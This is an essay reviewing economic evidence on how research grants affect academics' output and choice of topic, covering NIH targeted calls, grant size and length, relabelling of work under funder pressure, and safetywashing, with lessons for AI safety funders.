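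Early-career researchers may gain more from grants than mid-career researchers. *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics*, a 1998 working paper by Arora and Gambardella, estimated that 10% more funding raised young economists' quality-adjusted output by about 7%. For mid-career economists, the effect was practically zero.

### Results from other funders

If the NIH effect is small because unsuccessful applicants can get other money, grants should do more where alternatives are scarce, as in Norway, where the Research Council is the main funder in every discipline. Adda and colleagues used a cutoff design on 13,474 applications made to the council from 2011 to 2018. They found that a grant added 5.14 articles between two and four years after the application. Unsuccessful applicants published 9.07 articles, so the gain was 57%, many times the relative gain at the NIH.

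For the Norwegian estimate, Adda and colleagues didn't have full records of which panel judged which application, so they inferred the cutoffs from the grades of successful applications in each programme and year. Their cutoff-based estimate is also larger than the raw gap between winners and losers, which was only about three articles. It would normally be smaller, because selection inflates the raw gap. This could be because people near the cutoff benefit unusually strongly from a grant, or because the inferred cutoffs are wrong, so I would put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

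Adda and colleagues' review of earlier studies includes a more extreme case. After the USSR collapsed and domestic support for science largely disappeared, an emergency programme gave grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. According to a 2017 study by Ganguli, the grants more than doubled recipients' publications and led some of them to stay in science. This fits the idea that a grant matters most when researchers have little other support, though few professors at well-funded universities are in that position today.

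Results from ordinary programmes are mixed. In Chile, a 2012 study by Benavente and colleagues found that national research grants increased the number of publications but not their quality. In the Netherlands, a 2013 study of an applied research funder found a significant effect from its themed calls, but none from its programme open to all disciplines. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety funders, which mostly run themed calls. However, open programmes in Norway generally had larger effects than the others, so the Dutch pattern may not hold elsewhere.

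Mairesse and colleagues cite a 2015 study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, in which receiving a grant was associated with a 3% to 5% increase in annual publications, or 5% to 8% when weighted by citations. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that the Russian grants had no effect on articles or citations in medicine. The paper's literature review found that estimates vary widely and that no randomised study had tested whether grants make researchers more productive.

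Career stage doesn't consistently explain the differences between these results. The American studies of fellowships and economics grants suggest larger gains for people early in their careers. But in Norway, researchers with less than ten years' experience gained less than more experienced ones, and the Russian grants to young scientists had no detectable effect. The kind of award may matter more than career stage. A fellowship that pays someone's salary can determine whether they stay in research, while a project grant usually goes to someone who already has a job.

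The most recent of these studies has a weaker design because it has no rejected applicants to compare with the winners. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, linked 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020 to their winners' publications. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a researcher's output after an award and subtracts the change over the same years among researchers who had not yet won one but later would.

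Publications rose after an award in all four NSF divisions studied, with estimates between 0.071 and 0.079. The units of these estimates are unclear. The outcome is defined as a yearly count of papers, which would make the gain less than one paper in ten years, but if the analysis used logarithms, the gain would be 7% to 8%. Average citations per paper fell in all four divisions, although the fall was not statistically significant in one of them.

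Comparing earlier winners with later ones removes some selection bias, because everyone in the sample was good enough to win eventually, but it doesn't account for why some won earlier. Professors often apply when a project is going well, and papers from that project would have appeared soon afterwards even without the award. Gao and colleagues found no sign that winners were already pulling ahead before their awards, but they still describe their results as associations. They also excluded anyone who won two or more NSF grants, which probably removed many of the most successful researchers.

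### Funding people for longer

All these studies compare getting a particular award with not getting it, but a funder also has to decide what kind of award to offer. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the NIH.

The institute funds individual scientists and lets them change direction freely. Its appointments usually last five years and are typically renewed at least once, and the first review is lenient. Anyone who loses an appointment gets two more years of funding to find other support. NIH grants usually last three to five years and pay for a specific project, and their renewal depends much more on results. The study's theory is that scientists take more risks when funders tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

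The institute had no numerical score to provide a cutoff, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each person's chance of being appointed from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and highly cited papers as senior author. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. A prize winner with an estimated chance p received a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), so someone with a 10% chance counted one-ninth as much as someone with a 50% chance.

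In this comparison, an appointment increased a scientist's output by 39% and their number of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that investigators were doing riskier research and were not simply rising stars whom the institute had spotted early.

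The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear, because the investigators published 39% more papers and the share that flopped seems to have stayed about the same. Their choice of topics is better evidence, since the topics became more novel and moved further from their earlier work. Their later NIH applications, from 2003 to 2008, also got worse scores than those of the prize winners. NIH reviewers may have disliked risky proposals, but investigators with generous funding may also have put less effort into their applications.

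The larger problem is selection, because the institute's jury studied each finalist's work and plans in detail and could have recognised promise that doesn't show up in funding totals or citation counts. Investigators also had bigger budgets, more prestige and perhaps better students, any of which could raise their citations regardless of the renewal rules. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a model built around a narrow elite would scale. The study is good evidence that this combination of money, freedom and status was associated with more outstanding papers. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from longer and more flexible funding, so an AI safety funder shouldn't expect the same gain from only adding two years to its grants.

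### The effect of total funding

One grant can have a small effect even if research funding as a whole has a large one. Suppose ten equally able professors each have $1 million and each publish ten papers. One of them then loses her $1 million, and the other funders rearrange their grants until all ten have $900,000. If each now publishes 9.5 papers, the lost grant would seem to have had no effect when she is compared with the other nine, even though the group's total has fallen from 100 papers to 95.

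Jacob and Lefgren acknowledge that their estimate compares an NIH grant with an applicant's next best option, assuming the rest of the NIH's budget still exists. The estimate also leaves out help that grant winners give to other researchers. If a winner shares a method and a rejected applicant publishes more because of it, the gap between them shrinks even though the grant has done more good.

To study the effect of total funding, economists need cases where some research areas get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses funding differences that arose from how the NIH ranked applications. Committees organised by scientific field ranked proposals on many diseases together, and each disease institute then funded its own proposals in order of rank.

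This made funding partly a matter of luck. A cancer proposal might come eighth in a committee where the proposals on other diseases were weak, while an equally good one came eleventh in a committee where they were stronger. The cancer institute would fund the first and might have to turn down the second. Azoulay and colleagues added up this windfall money for each combination of disease, scientific field and year. They compared areas with similar numbers of applications near the cutoff, and similar scores and ranks, that received different amounts of money.

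A study of 153,076 National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants from 1980 to 2005, and of patents granted up to 2012, found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies, or one for every two to three grants. The study counted all company patents that drew on similar research, whether or not the NIH had paid for any of it, so the total would not have risen if public money had only replaced research that companies would have done themselves. More than half of the extra patents were mainly relevant to a different disease from the one the money was meant for, so an evaluator who looked only at the intended disease would have missed most of the benefit.

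The patent figure is hard to reconcile with the view that extra research money achieves nothing, but it doesn't prove that unsuccessful NIH applicants found other funding. Patents measure something different from papers, and part of the effect may come from companies using published results, which could happen even if none of those applicants replaced their grants. The figure also doesn't carry over to AI safety, where a useful result may never lead to a patent.

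The two NIH studies are relevant to different funding decisions. The comparison of winners and losers is more relevant when Coefficient Giving chooses between two similar professors, since the one it turns down may well carry on with other money. Doubling its whole research budget would change the total available to the field, because it is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Other funders could not easily make up a difference of that size, so the effect per dollar could be much larger than a study of its individual applicants would suggest.

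## Whether funding changes what academics work on

Studies of how grants affect academic output mostly count papers, but an AI safety funder mainly cares what the papers are about. Suppose a professor would publish ten papers on computer vision over five years without a grant. If a grant leads her to make four of the ten about safety instead, a study that counts papers will find no effect. The same study will find a 20% gain if the grant leads her to publish twelve papers on computer vision, even though none of them are about safety.

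*The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers 2016) points out that academics keep a lot of control over what they study, so funders have to influence them by changing the rewards for different kinds of work. Few policies have changed those rewards cleanly enough for economists to measure the effect, but President Bush's 2001 restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research did. Myers cites a 2012 study by Furman and colleagues, which found that American scientists' work on the subject fell 30% to 40% behind that of scientists abroad. The restriction did affect the direction of research, but American scientists caught up in later years, largely by collaborating with foreign colleagues.

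### The NIH's targeted calls

Scientists who apply to the NIH usually propose their own projects. The NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a single competition on a topic the agency has picked. A special panel reviews the proposals, and anyone it turns down can resubmit only through the ordinary open competition. These targeted calls are the closest well-studied equivalent of a call for AI safety proposals.

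*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to make a scientist change research direction. The data run from 2002 to 2009, and a typical award was $2 million to $3 million over four years, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the working paper.

NIH staff told Myers that the topics come from members of Congress, who ask for research on particular diseases, and from the staff themselves, who look for "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. The calls therefore probably lean towards subjects that scientists find unattractive. AI safety funders also look for neglected topics, which makes the comparison more useful, but some of the reluctance that Myers measured could be dislike of the topics rather than the difficulty of switching to them.

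### Measuring the distance to a topic

To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison uses an algorithm that the PubMed database developed to suggest related articles. For two documents a and b, it calculates

similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of term j in a) × (weight of term j in b)

where the sum covers every term. A term's weight in a document rises with how often the document uses it and falls with how common it is in the literature as a whole. Two abstracts that both mention cells hardly become more similar, while two that repeatedly name the same rare virus become much more so.

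Myers expresses distances in standard deviations of the similarity between scientists' earlier papers and the new projects they propose. One standard deviation is a small move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the average next project would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. Most people outside virology would call all three projects the same subject.

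Scientists are much more likely to apply for funding when the call is close to their own research. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

### The price of moving a scientist

Myers models the decision to apply roughly as follows:

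chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money in the call + d × expected competitors

The effects of similarity and money (b and c) are positive, and the effect of competition (d) is negative. If a call is one unit further from a scientist's work, the funder has to increase the money in it by b ÷ c units to keep her equally likely to apply.

A large call attracts many applicants, which puts others off, so an analysis that ignores competition underestimates how much money attracts scientists. Nobody records how many competitors a scientist expected, so Myers estimates it. He first predicts every scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone. For each scientist, he then adds up the predicted chances of all the others and uses the total as the expected number of competitors. In the versions of the model reported in the published appendix, this correction raises the estimated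 effect of money by 73% to 91%.

Even after the correction, the similarity between a scientist and a call matters far more than the call's funding. One version of the analysis covers 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the average chance of applying was about 5 in 10,000. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity added about 17 in 10,000 to that chance, while the same increase in funding added about 4 in 10,000.

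The best-known result is that a one-standard-deviation change of direction costs four times the usual funding, "an extra $1 million per year". It comes from the abstract of the 2018 working paper, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* reprints. The published abstract gives neither number and says only that a small change takes a substantial amount of money. But the estimate seems to have changed little. The published appendix still describes the trade-off as fourfold, and Myers's 2024 lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, give the elasticity as about 0.1, which means that 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

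The dollar figure depends on the size of a typical grant. An extra $1 million a year is a fourfold increase only if the original grant is about $333,000. The appendix gives average first-year awards of about $399,000 including overhead, and quadrupling that would cost an extra $1.2 million. Both figures reflect NIH grant costs in the 2000s, so the fourfold multiple is a safer guide than either dollar amount.

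The fourfold increase is also in *expected* funding, which depends on both the chance of winning and the size of the award, so a funder could achieve part of it by accepting more applicants. The NIH seems to have raised both, since Myers's slides describe awards under targeted calls as larger and easier to win. In the appendix, these awards are 8% to 22% larger, depending on the comparison. Dinerstein gives a premium of about 65%, which may come from an earlier version or include the better odds.

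Anyone who wins a grant under a targeted call gets the premium, including scientists who barely had to change their research. If an AI safety funder doubles the size of its grants to attract professors from distant fields, much of the extra money will probably go to people who would have applied for the original amount.

### What targeted grants produce and how long the change lasts

Directing research could make it worse if scientists do weaker work on topics they didn't choose. Myers found no sign of this. Dinerstein reports that targeted grants increased publications by 16% to 24%. In the published appendix, which covers applications from around 2004, winning a grant, targeted or not, raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7% after full adjustment. The published abstract suggests that targeted research may more than repay its extra cost because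 more productive scientists pursue it.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, also attribute the advantage to the kinds of science and scientists involved, not to the targeting itself. They cite a less favourable result from Carayol and Lanoë (2017), who studied a French funding agency created in 2005 and found that research from its themed calls was cited less than research from its open ones.

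Sources differ on how long the change of direction lasts. Dinerstein says it was short-lived and that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. Mancuso and Broström say that winners' papers drifted away from the call after a few years. But in slides from 2024, Myers says that the changes persist.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a lasting change. The published appendix tracks how similar winners' papers are to the call over the five years after the award decision. A typical award ran for four years, so only about one of those years falls after the funding ended, and papers from a funded project often appear after it ends. A result like this can show that winners kept to the topic while they were funded, but not that they stayed with it permanently.

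The grant itself may not cause the change. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied the 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research made between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely scientists' publications matched the text of each call, and compared the change over time among winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate.

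One explanation is that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts that they keep even if their proposal is rejected. In that case, the call changed the direction of research although the individual grants did not, and the foundation could have achieved much of the same effect by funding fewer projects. Another is that applicants were already moving towards the topic, and neither the call nor the grants had much effect. Mancuso and Broström say they can't fully separate these explanations. Their measure also depends on wording, so it could count applicants who adopted the foundation's terms without changing their work.

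The Swedish result doesn't rule out that funding changed what winners worked on. Reviewers may have picked the applicants whose work was already closest to the call, in which case winners had less to change. But the result seriously weakens the case for treating a grantee's new interest in safety as proof of a funder's influence, because rejected applicants might show the same change.

A funder that looks only at project descriptions may also overestimate its influence. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared projects funded by large European Union and NIH programmes with the resulting publications. It found that strategic funding clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the published research.

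### Changing the size or length of a grant

A funder might hope to influence researchers through a grant's terms as well as its topic. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested this by surveying professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant of a randomly chosen amount and duration, and to say how it would change their research. The options were riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to their current ones, larger versions of existing projects, and more accurate and reliable work.

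The size and length of the grant made little difference. A realistic change of 15% to 30% in either shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to build on what they were already doing, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore new directions. Neither size nor length affected how much they would focus on accuracy.

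Professors did have strong preferences about which grant they would like. Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant to a professor is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

where A is the amount, D is the duration, and γ measures how much the professor cares about money relative to time. They estimate γ at about 0.8, so a 1% larger grant is worth about four times as much as a 1% longer one. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 to have an extra year to spend the rest. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the winners do, which also bears on how to read the Howard Hughes results.

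The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and they may behave differently with a real award. The experiment also provides little evidence about targeted calls, because participants could spend the grant on any research they liked. Restricting the money to AI safety might change their plans far more than adding a year would.

The findings on preferences could still help an AI safety funder. Professors who could easily get money elsewhere cared more about the amount and less about the duration. A smaller, longer grant should therefore appeal relatively more to people with few other sources of funding, whose work is more likely to depend on the grant. Nobody seems to have tested whether offering such grants would noticeably change who applies to an AI safety call.

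### Who answers a call for AI safety proposals

If AI researchers behave like the NIH's biologists, a call for safety proposals will mostly attract people who already work on something very similar. They can switch easily and will probably do good work, but many would have done some of it anyway. Funding is likely to make more difference to what someone from a distant field works on, but such people are also harder to persuade.

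An applicant whose work is already close to AI safety can be the better choice for a funder, even if the project would probably happen without the grant. Suppose one professor already studies robustness, asks for $400,000, and has a 70% chance of doing much the same project without the grant. Another, equally able, works on databases and has only a 10% chance of doing a safety project on her own, but needs $1.6 million to switch. The funder pays about $1.3 million per additional project in the first case ($400,000 ÷ 0.3) and $1.8 million in the second ($1.6 million ÷ 0.9), so the first professor is the better choice. The second becomes better only if the first has more than about a 78% chance of going ahead anyway.

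I made up all the inputs here except the fourfold price, which I borrowed from biomedicine. The example also ignores freed money and the value of the second professor's work on databases.

Getting researchers to switch topics should be cheaper in machine learning than in biomedicine, perhaps much cheaper. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning group can use the same chips and much of the same code to study either image recognition or deception by language models. However, Myers's estimate also reflects specialised knowledge and scientists' attachment to their own questions, and AI researchers have both. None of these studies gives a comparable estimate for computer science, so how much cheaper it would be is a guess.

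Even when researchers can switch topics easily, the additionality of a grant may be low. If a professor can move from robustness to AI safety in a few weeks, she may do so without a grant when the subject becomes fashionable, and she can leave just as easily when the money runs out. Additionality is probably highest for grants to researchers who could easily do the work but have so far had no reason to. Funders are probably more likely to find them through active grantmaking than through an open call.

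A second reply is that young researchers are easier to move because they have invested less in one subject. This makes sense for doctoral students who have not yet chosen a topic, but the evidence on junior academics is less encouraging. In Mancuso and Broström's 2023 working paper, the lack of a shift towards the call's topic was particularly striking among junior grantees. Among NIH applications from around 2004, new investigators made up 19.5% of applicants to targeted calls and 25.9% to open competitions. Myers and Tham also find that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among tenured professors.

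One possible reason is that junior academics have to build a reputation before they come up for tenure, and changing subject can slow them down. Doctoral students face less of this pressure. If this explanation is right, fellowships for people choosing a thesis topic may redirect research for less money than grants to assistant professors, but none of these studies tests that directly.

### The criticism that funders have steered the field

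Some critics worry instead that philanthropists have too much influence over what AI safety researchers study. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority) have merged into one AI safety community. They say this community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and that large amounts of capital have flowed into the field. On this view, a small group's beliefs about which dangers matter could shape a whole area of research.

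The criticism that funders distort the field assumes that their money has a large effect on what academics work on. If the same professors would have written the same papers anyway, the grants can't have distorted the field. A funder therefore can't easily tell its critics that it only supports work already under way while telling its donors that its grants built the field.

The criticism could still hold if no professor changed their mind, because a funder can change a field by choosing who gets to stay in it. Suppose 20 young researchers all have firm views about AI, and a funder pays the salaries of the 10 who worry most about extinction while the others leave for industry. A study comparing each researcher's papers before and after the funding would find no change in topic, even though the field would end up with a different set of concerns.

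The scale of funding also matters. Myers cautions in his slides that his results apply to targeted calls at the scale the NIH used in those years, when scientists could always turn to its much larger open competitions. Dinerstein quotes the working paper's view that meaningful long-run change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". AI safety has one dominant funder, which makes it closer to that situation than a one-off NIH call was, so the small response in biomedicine isn't strong evidence that AI safety funders have had little influence.

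Such influence may or may not be harmful. Myers's slides describe a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers put too little effort into technologies that nobody will pay for yet, because someone else may overtake their work before it becomes valuable. This is an argument for philanthropists to support subjects that are neglected, as AI safety once was. But Myers also notes that scientists stuck in an unfashionable field can prove very useful if it later becomes important. Researchers' reluctance to switch subjects makes AI safety grants less effective, but it also keeps other subjects from losing all their researchers to whatever donors currently favour.

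## Telling a change of topic from a change of label

Moving scientists to a new subject is expensive (Myers estimates that a small move takes about four times the usual funding), but rewording a proposal takes almost no effort. A funder that receives more proposals about AI safety therefore needs to know whether academics are doing different research or describing the same research differently.

Suppose a professor studies why image classifiers fail on unusual photographs. If she runs the experiments she had already planned and calls them AI safety in her application, she is relabelling, which means describing work in a funder's terms without changing it. If she keeps the project but adds an experiment on whether an attacker could trigger the failures deliberately, she has changed its emphasis, and the grant may have added that one experiment. If she drops images and starts studying whether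 language models conceal their reasoning, she has changed topic. Relabelled work would have gone ahead anyway, so the grant can at most free up another funder's money.

Some work serves two purposes from the start, so it can interest a safety funder without a new label. In the forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected to a $1,045,620 grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Princeton for a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI agents perform. At least two grants under the same call had gone to professors who were developing agents. Such a test can warn people about dangerous abilities and also help developers improve their products. Either description can be accurate, so the funder has to ask whether the professors would have built the test anyway.

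### The argument for discounting growth

The case for suspecting that much of a funded field's growth is relabelling goes as follows:

1. Researchers want money.
2. Funders judge work by its description.
3. Descriptions are cheap to change.
4. Measured growth in a funded topic therefore overstates real growth.

Researchers want money, but they won't necessarily misdescribe their work to get it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) says that researchers have strong incentives to cut corners in applications because success rates are low and they depend on grants. It also cautions that nearly all the evidence on the moral problems of competitive funding comes from surveys of convenience samples. *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (2026) notes that researchers have to meet or adapt to funders' themes but rarely struggle to find calls that suit their interests.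 A professor with several suitable calls has less reason to disguise her work.

How researchers describe their work matters a lot in open competitions. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) reports that professional writers often produce higher-scoring proposals than researchers can on their own. This is based on one person's experience of applying for grants and serving on panels, and reviewers also look at track records. A grantmaker who approaches a professor after reading her papers relies less on her proposal. Descriptions matter again when funders add up their spending by topic. The NIH, for example, reports its spending in more than 300 categories, which software assigns from the text of each award.

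Recent events at the NIH show how easily award descriptions can change. In 2025 the agency told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, examined 5,461 continuing awards whose summaries had contained terms from a list of 235. About 40% had lost all of those terms a year later, compared with fewer than 0.1% the year before.

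The NIH's official figures for minority health research changed with the wording of project summaries. Among projects that the NIH had counted in this category and was still funding, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

These edits followed the funder's instructions, so they don't show how often researchers relabel by choice. Some may also have changed more than the wording. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a population's name, and found 49 had recast their stated aims. Among linked clinical trials, 7 of 45 dropped the population from their eligibility criteria where the summary had dropped the name, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary was unchanged. But new trials naming the population were about equally common in both groups.

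Relabelling makes a topic's growth look larger than it is only if the relabelled share is rising. Suppose 20 of the 100 projects on a topic are relabelled. If the total doubles to 200 and 40 are relabelled, real projects also double, from 80 to 160. If 80 of the 200 are relabelled, real projects grow by only 50%, from 80 to 120. A sudden increase in funding could plausibly raise the relabelled share, but that needs evidence.

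Relabelling may explain only part of a measured change. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, recorded spending on minority health research fell by $553.7 million between fiscal 2024 and 2025. About a fifth of this decline came from continuing projects that left the category after dropping a population's name.

The gap between project descriptions and publications in European health research is also hard to interpret. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, classified fewer than 5% of the projects in the European Union's 2015–2021 health programme as basic biomedical research, yet such research still made up a substantial part of the programme's publications. The gap could come from relabelling, or from researchers having to promise benefits to patients in their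 proposals but reporting laboratory findings in their papers.

### Economists and the flagged words

The clearest test of how academics' wording responds to funding comes from a threat to withdraw it. In early 2025, US agencies began screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied whether economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money then used such words less. Economists usually release working papers before journal review, so the release date is close to the time of writing.

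The data cover 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Rohner and colleagues called a university exposed if the federal share of its research spending was above the US median, and a US paper exposed if at least half its authors worked at such universities. Words like "equity" and "bias" also have technical meanings in economics, so they used a language model to classify whether each flagged word in an abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. The main estimate is the change in the share of exposed papers using a flagged word in one of these senses, minus the change in that share among other US papers.

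| Comparison, before and after the start of 2025 | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and other US papers | −2.7 percentage points | 0.025 |
| Exposed US papers and UK papers | −3.0 points | 0.068 |
| Same author, classified by each paper's team | −2.7 points | 0.047 |
| Same author, classified by own university | −1.2 points | 0.22 |

A fall of 2.7 points is substantial, since only about 11% of all papers use a flagged word in these senses. The last row tests most directly whether individuals changed their writing, because it assigns each author to the university they were at before the policy began. It is also the weakest result. A simpler count of flagged words in abstracts, regardless of meaning, shows no fall, so the main finding depends on the language model's judgements. Rohner and colleagues checked these judgements against the subject codes that authors give their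 papers, and the two matched reasonably well.

Rohner and colleagues then tried to find out whether economists had changed their subjects or only their vocabulary. About half of the fall came from papers whose main research question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that more than incidental wording changed. However, neither half is statistically significant on its own. The count also included only papers that contained a flagged word, so it could not distinguish an economist who stopped writing about women's wages from one who kept writing about them but replaced every flagged term.

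To get around this, the language model also classified each abstract's topic without using the list. This second measure helps little for gender and race, because 85% of papers on those topics used a flagged word before 2025. Only 25% of papers about the environment did, so authors could easily avoid the words without changing the subject. The use of flagged environmental words fell by 1.0 point at exposed universities relative to other US universities (p = 0.061), while the share of papers about the environment barely changed. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but the estimates are imprecise.

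The share of papers on sensitive subjects could also fall if economists wrote more about other things. Rohner and colleagues found no significant difference in papers per author between exposed and other US universities. Relative to the UK, US output of papers using the flagged words in these senses fell by about 20% and output of other papers fell by about 3%, but the difference between these declines is uncertain (p = 0.056).

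The main result also holds after excluding papers that acknowledge federal funding. Economists therefore seem to have changed their wording even where no grant depended on it, though the study can't show how much of the research itself changed. An offer of money for AI safety is a different kind of pressure from a threat to a whole university's funding, so its effect may be larger or smaller.

### Evidence from AI safety

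No comparable study of AI safety seems to exist, and most of the debate has taken place on online forums. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspects that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would spend the money on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. The commenter is happier with funding a particular professor's project, which a donor can judge on its merits. The distinction is sensible because a donor has little control over a permanent endowment once the university has it, but the comment gives no example of a university relabelling existing work in this way.

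A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a similar doubt about professors whom the Future of Life Institute lists as part of its AI safety community. Students seeking the Vitalik Buterin fellowship need an adviser who will support their safety research, and the commenter worried that academics have an incentive to be dishonest about this if it brings in funding. The commenter knew about a dozen of the listed professors at least slightly and thought that perhaps one or two would really support exploratory work, but admitted that this could be wrong. The discussion was about new approaches to the core problems of aligning AGI, so a professor could fail this standard while doing valuable safety research of another kind.

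The largest of these disputes concerned three grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2020, 2022 and 2023 to an MIT group led by Neil Thompson. *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* (defun, 2024), posted in July 2024, questioned the grants and criticised two of Thompson's papers, one on the computing needs of deep learning and one on the cost of automating tasks with computer vision. Commenters disagreed about whether forecasting AI's economic effects helps to reduce catastrophic risks.

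Peter Slattery, who disclosed ties to the group, replied that these were not AI safety grants, that the funder had not paid for either paper, and that much of the funded work might not have appeared yet. His point about timing is strong, because the largest grant, $13.3 million from 2022, was to last four years. As for the label, Open Philanthropy described the research as modelling the trends and impacts of AI and computing, but also placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. In 2025 it gave the group another $3.6 million under the same description and focus area, according to Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research 2025* (2025).

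Nothing in this dispute shows that Thompson's group relabelled anything. The grant descriptions were clear about the subject, and the funder, not the group, filed the work under AI risk. Still, anyone who measures academic AI safety by adding up grants in that focus area would count more than $20 million for research that Slattery, who works with the group, says is not only about AI safety.

### Safetywashing

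A separate criticism is that some research presented as safety research mainly makes AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a technique as safety research when it does not improve safety disproportionately compared with a model's other properties. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capabilities score and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

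Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general ability. Across chat models, the rank correlation with general ability was 79% for MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers satisfy people. It was negative for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They named grant applications as one of three causes of safetywashing, because researchers have a reason to present capability work to grantmakers as safety work. They didn't examine any applications, so this is a plausible conjecture.

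Those results describe the models of 2024, and later work has complicated them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when they counted only the safe records that a model recognised as safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. So whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or capability can depend on the scoring method and the models tested.

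Other critics have turned to different weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks defined in advance. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who develop safety benchmarks were often unsure whether anyone used them.

For a funder, safetywashing and relabelling are separate problems. A database researcher who takes a grant to build a safety benchmark has changed topic, even if the benchmark turns out to measure general ability. A professor who relabels a good robustness project as safety work may be doing research that reduces risk, but the grant didn't cause that research.

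### Tests that a new description cannot pass

Xie and colleagues checked award summaries against records made for other purposes, such as trial registrations. AI safety has no trial registry, but a funder can look for changes that take more effort than rewriting a summary.

The most direct check is to compare a professor's methods before and after the grant. If her "safety" papers train the same classifiers on the same photographs and report the same measures of accuracy as her earlier work, probably only the label has changed. The funder has to look at what each experiment tests as well as the code, because a group can reuse old code to study a new question.

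New co-authors from the field are also evidence of a change of topic, since they have to agree to the collaboration and spend months on it. But a professor who moves her whole group to a new topic may keep publishing with the same people, so a lack of new co-authors doesn't rule out a change of topic.

The citations in a professor's papers are useful if the funder looks at where they appear. Anyone can add a few safety papers to an introduction, but using another group's safety method in an experiment takes more work. Being cited by other safety researchers is harder still for a professor to arrange, although those citations take years to accumulate and researchers in a small field may cite each other generously.

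Students' later jobs reflect decisions with serious consequences for the students. If several of a professor's students go on to work on safety, her group probably trained them in something relevant. But they may have chosen her because they already cared about safety, and a job title can mention safety even when the work has little to do with it.

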